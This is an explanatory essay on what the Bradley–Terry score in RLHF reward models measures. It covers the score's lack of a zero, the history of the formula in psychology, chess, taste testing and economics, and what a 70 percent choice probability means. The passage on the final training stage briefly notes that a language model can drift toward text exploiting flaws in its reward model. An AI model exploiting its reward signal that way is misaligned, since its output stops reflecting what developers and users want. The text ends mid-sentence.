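# Whether the Bradley–Terry score in reward modeling measures preference or quality

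## What is a reward model's score, and what might it measure?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. To train one, developers have annotators, often paid workers, choose between two responses to the same prompt, and they fit the model to a large collection of these choices. Companies that build chatbots then adjust the chatbot's underlying language model until it produces responses that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

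Most reward models of this kind use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. The further one response's score is above another's, the more likely annotators are to pick it. The score could be an estimate of what people prefer or of how good the response is, and the formula is compatible with both. For many pairs the distinction makes no difference because people prefer the better response, but it matters when they don't.

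### From choices to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), divides the standard procedure into three stages. Developers begin with a language model that has learned to continue text and train it further on example responses that people wrote. They then collect comparisons and fit the reward model to them. Finally, they use the reward model's scores to train the language model again. Developers use comparisons because tone, politeness and creativity are hard to capture in one "correct" response, and because most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

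A comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on many language models, shows how little information a label contains. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response gives only the name Jacob Zuma, who had left office years earlier. The other correctly names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change, and advises the user to check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second. The training data include only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. The annotator may have preferred the second response because it was correct, fuller or courteous, but the label is the same in each case.

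Annotators sometimes rank more than two responses, and developers then split the ranking into pairs. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, annotators for OpenAI's InstructGPT project ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. Another AI model can also make the comparisons instead of people.

To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a small layer that outputs one number. They then adjust the model's parameters so that its scores fit the choices. The Bradley–Terry model defines what "fit" means:

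P(A chosen over B, given x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two responses to it, and r(x, A) is A's score. The sigmoid, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), turns any score difference t into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A large positive difference gives a probability close to 1, and a large negative difference gives a probability close to 0.

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.2. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model's prediction is that annotators pick A about 69 times in 100. (Whether that describes one annotator who wavers or a crowd that disagrees is a separate matter, and the arithmetic is the same either way.)

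Training needs a measure of how badly the predictions miss. For a single comparison this is the loss:

Loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

The loss uses the natural logarithm, and developers average it over all the comparisons in the dataset. If the annotator picked A, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the annotator picked B, to which the reward model gave a probability of only 0.31, the loss is about 1.17. Each training step changes the parameters to lower the loss, which raises the score of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The change is larger when the model gave the annotator's choice a lower probability. If 69 annotators in 100 pick A and 31 pick B, the upward and downward changes cancel out when the difference in scores is 0.8. The calculation uses no information about whether A is true, useful or safe, except what the choices themselves carry.

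### The missing zero

Adding 5 to both scores gives A 7.0 and B 6.2, but the difference is still 0.8 and the probability is still 0.69. The loss does not change either, so no number of comparisons could show that 2.0 and 1.2 were the right scores and the new ones wrong. The score therefore has no natural zero. It does have a unit, because doubling both scores doubles the difference to 1.6 and raises the probability to about 0.83.

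The constant added to the scores can also differ from prompt to prompt. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt and subtracting 40 from every score for another would leave the predicted choices unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states the general result that any function of the prompt alone cancels out. A trained reward model will still return definite scores for both prompts, but the comparisons did not determine how the scores for one prompt relate to those for the other.

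This limits what the score could measure. A high score does not mean that a response is good, even if the reward model has learned everything it could from the comparisons. Two dreadful responses can score 7.0 and 6.2. Scores of 3 for a poem and 2 for a proof don't show that the poem is better, because the two answer different prompts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against a related mistake, taking the output for a calibrated probability that the answer is correct, and calls the output a learned "preference or utility signal" instead. If the score measures quality, it can only be relative quality among responses to the same prompt.

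### How the score trains a language model

In the last stage the language model produces responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Left to itself this process tends to go wrong, because the language model can drift towards odd text that happens to exploit flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty. The quantity they maximize is

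average of r(x, y) − τ × KL(π, π_ref)

where y is a response that the language model generates, π is the language model in training, and π_ref is the version from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' probabilities for responses have moved apart. The number τ sets the price of moving.

In the best solution to this problem, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/τ) (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*). Suppose A and B, with scores of 2.0 and 1.2, are the only two possible responses and the old model produced them equally often. With τ = 1, the new model produces A about 2.2 times as often as B. With τ = 0.1, the ratio is e^8, or nearly 3,000 to 1. Adding 5 to both scores again makes no difference. At τ = 0.1, training turns a gap that corresponded to a 69–31 split among annotators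 into a near certainty in the product's behavior, whatever the score measures. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that errors that look small in the reward model can grow large in the language model trained on it.

Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, a method from 2023, applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the language model's own probabilities, which then serve as the score. The same question about what the score means still applies.

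As of 2026, pairwise reward models supply only part of the reward in training. Programs that check a sum or run code also supply reward, as do language models that grade a response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a StepFun model, describes a system that uses all three. Rubrics are becoming more common for open-ended tasks, where *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) calls them increasingly the default and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its developers replaced conventional scalar reward models with a model that judges with rubrics. However, Lambert observes that even models trained heavily on checkable answers still go through a good deal of RLHF.

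### Preference, quality and the designer's standard

An example can help separate the possible meanings of the score. A user writes that a shirt costs $80 after a 20 percent discount and asks for the original price. One response warmly thanks the user for the question, explains that one simply adds the 20 percent back on, calculates 20 percent of $80 as $16, and gives the price as $96. The other response is just "$100", which is correct because 20 percent off $100 leaves $80. If 69 out of 100 annotators nevertheless choose the first response, some because they don't check the arithmetic and some because they like its friendly tone, a reward model fitted to these choices will score it 0.8 higher than the second.

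On the *preference reading*, the score estimates what some person or population prefers. Most people in this group picked the friendly response and the scores reflect that, so the scores are correct. The mistake about the shirt was for the annotators to weigh. A score could still be wrong, for instance if the 100 annotators were unlike the users whose preferences the developers wanted to know, or if some annotators clicked the wrong button.

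The *quality reading* treats the score as an estimate of how good a response is by a standard that annotators can get wrong. For a question with one correct answer, that standard obviously includes correctness, so the reward model has ranked the responses in the wrong order because it learned from bad evidence. More annotators of the same sort would not help, because they would make the same mistake and leave the developers more confident in it.

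A third candidate is the *designer's standard*, which the score estimates when developers ask annotators to judge as the developers themselves would. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls this role "extension", since annotators extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. Coyne's clearest case is InstructGPT, whose researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". An annotator in this role who finds the friendly response more pleasant, but knows that the designers put accuracy first, should choose "$100."

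The designers' standard can differ from quality, though the two are easy to confuse because designers usually want correct answers to win. Coyne allows for this, saying that designers who want to follow an objective standard should select annotators who are good at following it, in which case the distinction matters much less. But designers can still make mistakes. If their own answer key had contained the same discount error, an annotator who chose $96 would have met their standard and still been wrong about the shirt. In practice, designers can overrule an annotator for departing from their judgment if they want that judgment reproduced, but not if they want to know what people prefer.

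Coyne also describes a role in which annotators decide how a system should behave rather than estimate anything. A representative group might have the authority to do this, much as a legislature does, and its choices would then count because of who made them. This explains why developers should follow the labels. The score can still be read as a measure of preference, with a political reason to care about it.

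### How researchers describe the score

Papers on reward modeling seldom choose between these readings, and often use both. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) uses both in one sentence, describing the reward model as "a proxy for human preference" that "evaluates the quality of a response". Liu and colleagues write in their introduction that the reward model approximates human preferences, but when they give the formula, they say the score estimates an unobserved reward "measuring the quality of the response". Lambert equates the two, and explains text "of high quality" as the chosen answer in a pair.

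In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) first say the score indicates how well a response "aligns with human preferences". A few lines later they fit the model to approximate a "ground-truth reward function", which sounds like something the annotators could get wrong. In their main experiments, this ground truth is a set of ratings from several language models, so it is neither a record of what people prefer nor an independent check on whether the responses are good.

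"Quality" in such passages can fairly be read as shorthand for "what annotators tend to choose", and Raheja and Pochhi seem to signal this by putting the word in quotation marks. The shorthand does no harm with the two answers about the South African president, because the preferred response was also the correct one. It fails in the shirt example, because an engineer who finds the $96 answer ranked highest must decide whether to file a bug.

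Halpern and colleagues distinguish preference from quality. They define the probability as the chance that an annotator drawn at random from a population prefers one response to another, which is a fact about preferences. They object that standard practice instead treats annotators as interchangeable instruments and their disagreements as noise around a common truth. So whether the score is read as preference or quality can depend on how developers process the labels, even when they use the same formula and loss.

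*From Approximation to Emergence* describes the score most cautiously, as representing whatever aspects of a response the annotator or feedback system is using. What the score measures then depends on how the annotators judged, which the formula doesn't specify. A score of 0.8 carries information about correctness if they checked the arithmetic, or about warmth if they went by that, and the number alone doesn't show which they did.

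## What did this formula measure before language models?

In the 1920s a mathematician used the Bradley–Terry formula to rate chess players, and a psychologist used a close relative of it to measure how heavy objects feel. Statisticians later applied it to food, and economists to purchases and travel. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2023) lists playing strength, worth, skill, merit and rating among the names for the number attached to each item. These names refer to different things. Winning more often at chess is more or less what it means to be a stronger player, but one box can feel heavier than another without weighing more.

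### Weights, crimes and nationalities

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, published his "law of comparative judgment" in 1927. In one of his examples an observer lifts two cylinders and says which is heavier. If they are close in weight, the same observer will give different answers on different occasions. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) explains this by supposing that a cylinder does not feel equally heavy each time. The feeling varies around a typical value, and the observer picks whichever cylinder feels heavier at that moment. In full, the law is

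S1 − S2 = x12 × √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2)

where S1 and S2 are the typical felt weights, σ1 and σ2 are the amounts by which the feelings vary, and r is the correlation between those variations. The term x12 converts the observer's choices into a distance, using the bell curve. It is 0 if the observer picks each cylinder half the time, and about 0.71 if the observer picks the first 76 percent of the time.

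In the simplest case, r is zero and both σ's equal 1, so the square root is 1.414. If an observer compares a 104-gram cylinder with a 100-gram one a hundred times and calls the first heavier 76 times, the two differ in felt weight by 1.414 × 0.71, or about 1 unit. Replacing the bell curve with the similar logistic curve gives the Bradley–Terry formula. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, note that the two versions usually give very similar results.

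An experimenter can also weigh the cylinders on a balance, which gives a second number, in grams, that doesn't depend on how heavy they feel. The two numbers can disagree about which object is heavier. A large box usually feels lighter than a small box of the same weight, so a scale of felt weight should put the large box lower. That placement is correct if the experimenter is studying sensation, but it is an error if they are using people's judgments to estimate grams, and asking more people won't remove it.

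Observers can be unsure whether to report how something seems to them or what they think it is actually like. Thurstone's *The Measurement of Value*, a paper he read to a conference in 1952, gives the example of a grocery clerk who is good at judging the weight of a bag of sugar. If a psychologist asks how heavy the bag feels, the clerk will probably estimate its actual weight instead, which psychologists called the "stimulus error". Similarly, an annotator comparing two AI responses could report how good they think a response is when asked how much they like it, or the reverse.

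Experimenters who asked people to compare weights tried to remove other influences on the judgment. They used cylinders that looked alike, and careful experimenters even kept them at the same temperature so that warmth wouldn't show which one the observer had handled more. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone (1927) thought it probably safe to assume that such cylinders were equally ambiguous to the observer, but doubted this for English compositions. AI responses are much more like compositions, because they differ in tone, length and layout as well as correctness, and developers can't easily vary one of these while holding the others fixed.

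The law contains no term for physical weight, so Thurstone could also apply it where there was nothing to weigh. This means there can be no objective criterion for whether a judgment is correct under the law, as Thurstone's *Three Psychophysical Laws* (1927) states. The paper describes the percentages as "merely proportions of similar judgments".

One of Thurstone's first applications was to crime. For *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (Thurstone, 1927), 266 students saw 19 offenses in all 171 possible pairs and underlined the more serious offense in each. About 75 percent thought forgery worse than bootlegging. Thurstone said he was measuring seriousness as the students judged it, and that their judgments might be "quite wrong" by an objective standard. He checked whether the results were consistent with one another. The scale predicted that 83 percent of the students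 would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82 percent did. For some other pairs, the prediction was off by as much as 9 percentage points.

In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928), Thurstone asked 239 undergraduates which of two nationalities they would rather associate with. The question was about the students' own preferences, and he described their answers as "saturated with prejudice and bias". His law of comparative judgment still worked, with predictions that missed the observed percentages by 3 points on average. The percentages themselves changed by about 2 points when he repeated some of the pairs.

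So the same method fitted a question that the students might have answered wrongly and a question about whom they liked. A good fit shows that a group's choices can be arranged along a single scale, but it is no evidence that the scale measures quality, since a prejudice that most of the group shares will also produce orderly choices. Thurstone also found that high school students rated gambling as a much more serious offense after watching a film about a gambler. The rating would have risen whether the film had taught them something true about gambling or just frightened them.

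### Chess players

Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician better known for his work on set theory, wanted to rate chess players who had not all played one another equally often. His paper is from 1928, though many authors date it to 1929. He gave each player a positive number u, the playing strength, and assumed that

P(player 1 beats player 2) = u1 / (u1 + u2)

A player with strength 3 therefore beats a player with strength 1 three times in four. If the score is the logarithm of u, this is the sigmoid formula used for reward models. Multiplying every strength by the same number leaves the predictions unchanged, as does adding a constant to every score. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, explains that Zermelo set the scale by fixing the sum of the strengths, which was 100 in his worked example, the New York tournament of 1924.

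Zermelo's *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001 translation) begins with the ordinary tournament, in which every pair of players meets equally often and the organizers rank players by games won. Glickman points out that the formula ranks players in such a tournament in the same order as their total points. The formula becomes useful when some players have faced harder opponents than others.

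Arpad Elo's rating system, which American chess adopted in the early 1960s and the World Chess Federation in the early 1970s, has the same basis. In its usual form, a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the higher-rated player. A difference of 0.8 between two reward model scores would be about 139 Elo points.

Strength in this sense is the tendency to win, and nobody has to judge which player deserved the game. A rating can still be wrong, for instance because a player has improved since the last tournament, but further games will correct it. Under the model, if A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. Hamilton and colleagues show that this rule about odds is enough to derive the Bradley–Terry model. If C had a style that regularly defeated A, no set of ratings with a single number per player would fit all three.

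Chess also has a measure of how well people play that is separate from game results. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) estimated skill from the quality of a player's moves, as judged by chess programs that were ideally far stronger than any human, and tested its formulas on games by players with a wide range of Elo ratings. The two kinds of rating could differ for a player who makes mediocre moves but unsettles opponents into making worse ones. That player's Elo rating would still correctly predict results, as it is supposed to.

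Public rankings of chatbots use Elo's scale, and some call each comparison a battle. But in these rankings, a voter decides which response wins. A response that gives the shirt's original price as $96 wins 69 battles if 69 of 100 voters choose it, even though the correct price is $100.

### Roast pork

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered Zermelo's formula in 1952 while working on taste tests at an agricultural research station in Virginia. One of their examples used roast pork from hogs fed corn, corn with a peanut supplement, or corn with a large peanut supplement, according to the documentation of the dataset *Pork Tasting Data*. Two judges each compared meat from every pair of diets five times.

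Bradley (1982) reprints the results in *Paired Comparisons*. One judge chose the pork from the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons, and the other chose it in 7 of 10. When the model is fitted to each judge separately, the probability of choosing the first diet over the second is 10 percent for one and 64 percent for the other. Fitting it to both together gives 37 percent, which describes neither judge. Bradley's test found no clear difference between the diets in the combined data (chi-square of 1.07 with 2 degrees of freedom), but it found a disagreement between the judges that would arise by chance less than 2 percent of the time (chi-square of 8.50 with 2 degrees of freedom). The analysis does not imply that either judge was mistaken about the pork.

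Bradley's descriptions of the parameter can be read as referring to either preference or quality. In a talk from September 1952, published as *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation* (Bradley, 1953), he called the parameters "true ratings", which suggests that a taster could be wrong about them. But he defined them only by the choice probabilities they produce, and placed their logarithms on a "subjective continuum" like Thurstone's. The 1952 paper, as quoted in *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* (2000), had already recommended using the logarithms to compare items. Thirty years later Bradley wrote of "worth", in quotation marks, and presented the method as one for experiments with no natural measuring scale.

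The word "preference" was also used loosely from early on. Bradley writes that tasters may judge which sample they prefer or which is sweeter, smoother or whiter, and that he will "loosely refer to preference judgments" in either case. Agresti (1992) likewise introduces the model with wine tasters who say which chardonnay is preferable and fashion designers who say which fabric is softer. When developers of reward models call their labels "preference data", the annotators may not have been asked what they preferred.

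Bradley separated preference from quality through the choice of tasters. To learn what consumers prefer, he wanted a large, untrained panel that represented the market, usually with no standard to follow. A very small number of official graders evaluated quality, and they tried to apply the same scoring system for years. They also needed an absolute score, which comparisons can't provide.

Quality grades combined ratings of several attributes, so someone had to decide how much each counted. Bradley thought the weights could be worked out statistically if reliable grades were obtained in some other way. He could not see where such grades would come from, and conceded that the argument seemed somewhat circular.

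### Dinners and bus rides

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the formula from an assumption about how people choose from a larger set. Suppose a diner orders fish 50 percent of the time, steak 30 percent and pasta 20 percent. If the pasta runs out, Luce's choice axiom requires the odds between fish and steak to stay at 5 to 3, so the diner now orders fish 62.5 percent of the time. Hamilton and colleagues show that if choices always follow this rule, each option can be assigned a positive number, and the probability of choosing it is its number divided by the sum of the numbers for all the available options. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

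The assumption can fail even when the paired comparisons show nothing unusual. In a case from Thurstone's 1952 paper, two political candidates are equally popular on average, but people love or hate the first while few feel strongly about the second. They split the vote evenly. If a third candidate much like the second enters, the divisive candidate keeps half the votes and the other two get a quarter each. Under Luce's axiom, three candidates who tie in every pair would each get a third. Their Bradley–Terry scores would be identical, although a large part of the electorate hates one of them.

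The economist Daniel McFadden gave the formula its standard economic interpretation in 1974. In his random utility model, people choose the option with the highest utility for them. Part of that utility depends on things a researcher can observe, such as a bus's fare and travel time, and the rest looks random to the researcher. Under a particular assumption about the random part, the choices follow Luce's formula.

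In economics, the score represents what the chooser wants. A commuter who is wrong about the timetable may regret taking the bus, but that mistake is about how to get what they wanted. An economist who uses the model to forecast traffic has no separate standard for which journeys people ought to prefer.

A measure of taste can still be inaccurate, because it can fail to predict what people choose. Thurstone had several hundred men rate 40 foods on a nine-step scale of liking, and used the ratings to predict what they would select from 16 menus. Nearly all of the 56 predicted percentages were within 4 points. The exception was a choice between roast beef and fried chicken, where the error was 8 points. Poor predictions would have given him reason to distrust the ratings as a measure of liking, but no result could have shown that the men were wrong to like the foods they did.

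### What a comparison of AI responses resembles

For factual questions, the closest match is the comparison of lifted weights. Annotators report which answer seems right, and their judgments can be checked against the facts, just as judgments of heaviness can be checked against a balance. A chatbot's developer usually wants to know which answer is correct, not how convincing each one seemed, and so resembles an experimenter who has lost the balance and must estimate the weights from people's judgments. The match isn't perfect, since an answer to an arithmetic question is either right or wrong, while weight comes in degrees. Chess is a better comparison when nobody has to judge, as when a developer runs two programs and keeps the one that passes the tests.

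Choosing between two poems is more like choosing from a menu, if Thurstone was right that aesthetic value is "determined entirely by what goes on in the mind of the percipient". People who agree with him will want a large panel of ordinary readers, while people who think a good critic can see merits that most readers miss will want something like Bradley's official graders. The formula would work with either panel. Some complaints about a poem don't depend on taste, for example that it has twelve lines when the user asked for a sonnet.

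Judging answers to moral questions is most like judging crimes in Thurstone's study. If a user asks whether to report a friend for cheating in an exam, annotators who prefer the response that says yes probably think they are judging what is right, much as the students thought they were judging which crime was worse. Their judgments can't be checked the way judgments of weight can be checked with a balance, and people disagree about whether there are moral facts to measure. Thurstone avoided this problem by claiming only to measure how serious the students judged the crimes to be. Developers could likewise claim only that the score measures their annotators' moral opinions. To claim that it measures which response is morally better, they would need a separate argument that these annotators tend to be right.

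Developers often train a single reward model on all these kinds of prompts, so its scores may not measure the same thing for every prompt.

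## What does a 70 percent choice probability mean?

A Bradley–Terry probability can mean three different things, even for a single prompt. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. Response A recommends blotting the stain with dish soap and cold water, response B recommends covering it with salt, and the reward model's scores imply a 70 percent probability that an annotator picks A. This could mean that any one annotator, asked repeatedly, would pick A about 70 percent of the time. It could mean that 70 percent of people would pick A every time. Or it could mean that A is 70 percent likely to be the better advice.

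In the Bradley–Terry model, a 70 percent probability of choosing response A over response B means that A's score is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The difference is the same whether 70 percent of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, or everyone is torn and picks A 70 percent of the time. Training also works the same way in both cases. But a chatbot that always gives A will regularly disappoint the people who firmly prefer B, while people who are torn won't mind. If the responses describe ways to remove wine from a carpet, the user wants to know which method works, and people's choices may not show that.

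### Where the sigmoid comes from

Without some source of randomness, every annotator would pick the response with the higher score every time. McFadden's random utility model supplies it by adding a random amount, ε, to each score:

U_A = r_A + ε_A and U_B = r_B + ε_B

The annotator picks whichever response has the larger total. If each ε follows a normal distribution, the result is Thurstone's version of the formula. The Bradley–Terry model follows if each ε is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Under this distribution, ε is at most t with probability exp(−e^(−t)).

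To find how often A wins, suppose A's total comes out at some value u. B's total is lower than u with probability exp(−e^(r_B − u)). The probability density of A's total at u is e^(r_A − u) × exp(−e^(r_A − u)). Multiplying these and adding up over every possible u gives

P(A chosen) = ∫ e^(r_A − u) × exp(−(e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) × e^(−u)) du

Substituting w = e^(−u) leaves a standard exponential integral over w from 0 to infinity, and the answer is

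P(A chosen) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

With r_A = 0.85 and r_B = 0, this is 2.33 / 3.33, or 0.70.

The derivation holds whatever ε stands for. Lambert describes observed preferences as "a noisy reflection" of the items' underlying strengths, which leaves open whether the noise lies within a person or between people. But *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) divides each person's utility into a part that everyone shares and a part unique to that person, so the probability is the share of the population that prefers A.

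In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) likewise assume that each annotator's choice is fully determined. Annotators have different biases towards particular responses, and the only randomness is in which annotator the developer asks. However, they note that the same formula follows if the randomness is in the comparison itself, as when a chess player has a good or bad day. For an annotator, ε would then stand for passing changes in mood or attention.

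In an online explanation of their work, Sun, Shen and Ton interpret the probability differently. They assume that the two responses have true scores, and treat the probability as the annotator's chance of ranking them correctly. That chance is σ(β × difference in true scores), where β measures how well the annotator can tell responses apart. If the difference is 0.85, an annotator with β = 1 is right 70 percent of the time, one with β = 3 is right 93 percent of the time, and one with β = 0 is guessing. In this account, ε is the annotator's error, and an ideal annotator would have none.

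### Asking the same person twice

Psychologists had already met this ambiguity in test scores. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden's *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) explains it with an imaginary man, John, whose intelligence gives him a 0.70 probability of correctly answering "2 + 2". On the *stochastic subject* interpretation, the probability belongs to John, who would sometimes answer correctly and sometimes not. On the *repeated sampling* interpretation, it belongs to the population of people as intelligent as John. Of these people, 70 percent are certain to answer correctly and 30 percent are certain not to, so the only randomness is in whom the researcher picks. Borsboom and colleagues take the distinction from Holland's *On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models* (1990).

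The two interpretations are easy to confuse, because if every annotator has a 70 percent chance of picking A, about 70 percent of a large group will pick A. But a 70 percent share of the group doesn't imply that each annotator has a 70 percent chance. That inference requires local homogeneity, the assumption that everyone to whom the model assigns the same probability really has that probability. *Local Homogeneity in Latent Trait Models* (Ellis and van den Wollenberg, 1993) showed that ordinary models of test answers don't imply it. A standard reward model assigns the same probability to everybody, so for reward modeling the assumption would be that every annotator has the same chance of picking A.

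Ellis and van den Wollenberg also proved that local homogeneity is equivalent to the model holding in every subgroup of the population. A developer could therefore find evidence against local homogeneity by comparing subgroups. If 90 percent of professional cleaners and 50 percent of students picked A, 70 percent could not be every person's probability of picking A. But nobody can check every possible subgroup, and Borsboom and colleagues regard the assumption as untestable. A direct test would require one person to answer the same question many times without any answer affecting the next, which they say would take "intermediate brainwashing".

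Suppose 100 annotators each compare A and B once, and 70 pick A. Each annotator may have had a 0.7 probability of picking A, or 70 may firmly prefer A and 30 firmly prefer B. The labels look the same either way. Asking 100 new people wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because in both the number picking A would vary around 70 by the same amount, typically 4 or 5.

Asking the same people again would help, provided they had forgotten their first answers. An annotator who chooses afresh picks A both times with probability 0.49 and B both times with probability 0.09, and so agrees with himself or herself 58 percent of the time. Annotators with firm preferences agree with themselves 100 percent of the time. In general, let p be a particular annotator's probability of picking A. If p averages 0.7 across annotators, then

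share giving the same answer twice = 0.58 + 2 × (variance of p across annotators)

The variance in annotators' probabilities of picking A is 0 if every annotator has a 70 percent chance of picking A, and 0.21 if 70 percent always pick A and the rest always pick B. Mixtures fall in between. For example, if 40 of 100 annotators always pick A and the other 60 pick either answer with equal probability, A gets about 70 labels, and about 70 percent of the annotators would give the same answer if asked twice.

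*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports how consistent its annotators were. Participants compared responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, where one response in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68 percent). The figure was 74 percent for pairs where they had first called one response much better, and 59 percent where they had called it slightly better.

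Participants judged responses to their own queries, so differences between people can't explain these changes. A participant who picked a usual favorite 80 percent of the time would produce the same result, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The estimate is rough because only ten people took part, and answering "about the same" the second time counted as not repeating the choice. Even so, much of the randomness in these choices seems to come from within the person. The researchers therefore tested their reward model only on the strong preferences, which were more consistent.

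Most training datasets can't be checked in this way. Sun, Shen and Ton point out that developers usually have each response compared only once, so they have neither 100 labels for a pair nor repeated labels from one person. Public chatbot rankings differ because they compare whole models. The ranking they describe includes more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models.

With one label per pair, a reward model can reach 70 percent only by generalizing from comparisons it treats as similar, so the number can also come from questions the model fails to distinguish. Suppose the training data contain 100 cleaning questions, and on each one every annotator would choose the same response every time. They would choose the soap response for 70 questions and the salt response for 30, depending on the fabric and the stain. A reward model that hasn't learned to tell these questions apart will give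 the soap response a probability of 70 percent on all of them, even though no annotator is undecided and no two disagree.

### How likely is it that A is better?

If annotators are trying to report a fact, some of the variation in their labels is error. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, start from the way survey researchers treat error. When a survey asks how many hours of television someone watched, the true value belongs to the person who answers. In machine learning, the true value usually belongs to the item that the annotator labels. An annotator's label can then depart from the truth for three reasons:

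error = difficulty of the item + lasting tendencies of the annotator + passing noise

In one illustration, an annotator without medical knowledge twice gives the wrong answer about vitamin D and bone fractures, while a more expert annotator is right both times. In another, an annotator correctly accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, but later rejects the same claim. Asking twice reveals the lapse about Venus but not the misconception about vitamin D, which the annotator holds consistently.

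Chew and colleagues also describe a second version of the model, for subjective tasks, in which the truth may differ between annotators, so lasting differences between them needn't be errors. They offer a diagnostic for judging whether a set of labels fits better with one shared truth or many individual ones, which could help a developer decide whether to merge labels. The diagnostic couldn't show that a shared answer is correct, because annotators with the same misconception would also agree.

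For the carpet question, how often annotators repeat themselves therefore leaves open what their labels are about:

| How the 70 labels arise | If annotators report what they like | If annotators judge what works, and A works better | Same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every annotator picks A with probability 0.7 | Everyone is torn but leans towards A | Everyone is right 70 percent of the time | 58% |
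| 70 always pick A and 30 always pick B | Two groups have different tastes | 70 people know the answer and 30 are firmly mistaken | 100% |

Only an outside standard can show whether A is better. Someone could stain two pieces of the same carpet and try one method on each. If salt worked better, the annotators would have been right only 30 percent of the time. In the shirt example, where 69 of 100 annotators chose the wrong price, the outside standard is arithmetic.

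Suppose, though, that the annotators are known to be right 70 percent of the time. It's tempting to conclude that A is 70 percent likely to be better, but this confuses the reliability of one judge with confidence in the verdict of all of them. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, generalizes a formula that goes back to Condorcet's work on juries. In terms of odds, it is

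odds that A is better = prior odds × (p / (1 − p))^m

Here p is each judge's accuracy, and m is the number of votes for A minus the number for B. The formula assumes that judges are equally accurate whichever response is better and their errors are independent.

Suppose each judge independently picks the better response 70 percent of the time, and A and B were equally likely to be better before anyone voted. A single vote for A then makes the odds 7 to 3 that A is better, a probability of 70 percent. If ten judges vote 7–3 for A, the margin is 4 votes and the odds are (7/3)^4, or about 30 to 1. If a hundred judges vote 70–30, the margin is 40 and the odds are (7/3)^40, or about 500 trillion to 1. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to either vote still gives a probability of 0.7 and a score difference of 0.85. More votes in the same proportion make the 0.7 estimate more precise but don't move it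 towards 1.

The score difference, ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85, corresponds to the evidence in one vote, and each extra vote in the margin adds another 0.85 to the log odds. So σ(0.85) is the probability that A is better only for someone who began undecided and has seen a single vote for A. If someone already had good reason to think salt worked better and put the odds on A at 1 to 9, one vote for A would raise the probability only to about 21 percent.

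The enormous odds depend on knowing the judges' accuracy from another source. The votes alone can't provide it, because a 70–30 split for A is equally likely if A is better and the judges are right 70 percent of the time, or if B is better and they are right 30 percent of the time. Anyone who assumed that the annotators in the shirt example were 70 percent accurate would become almost certain that the original price was $96. The odds also assume that the judgments are independent, and 70 people who learned a household tip from the same source provide much less evidence than 70 separate experiments.

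None of this applies if the probability is the share of the population that prefers A. Polling 10,000 people can measure that 70 percent share more precisely, but it gives no reason to expect the true share to be 99 percent.

### Reward models that learn a spread

In the Bradley–Terry model, ε has the same spread for every response, so only the gap between scores can vary. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, the model can therefore represent disagreement among annotators only by shrinking that gap. This is why the divisive candidate in Thurstone's example would get the same score as a rival few people feel strongly about.

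Some recent reward models therefore return two numbers for each response, a mean score r and a spread s. Fang and colleagues start from Thurstone's law, with each response's utility varying independently along a normal curve, so the probability of choosing A is

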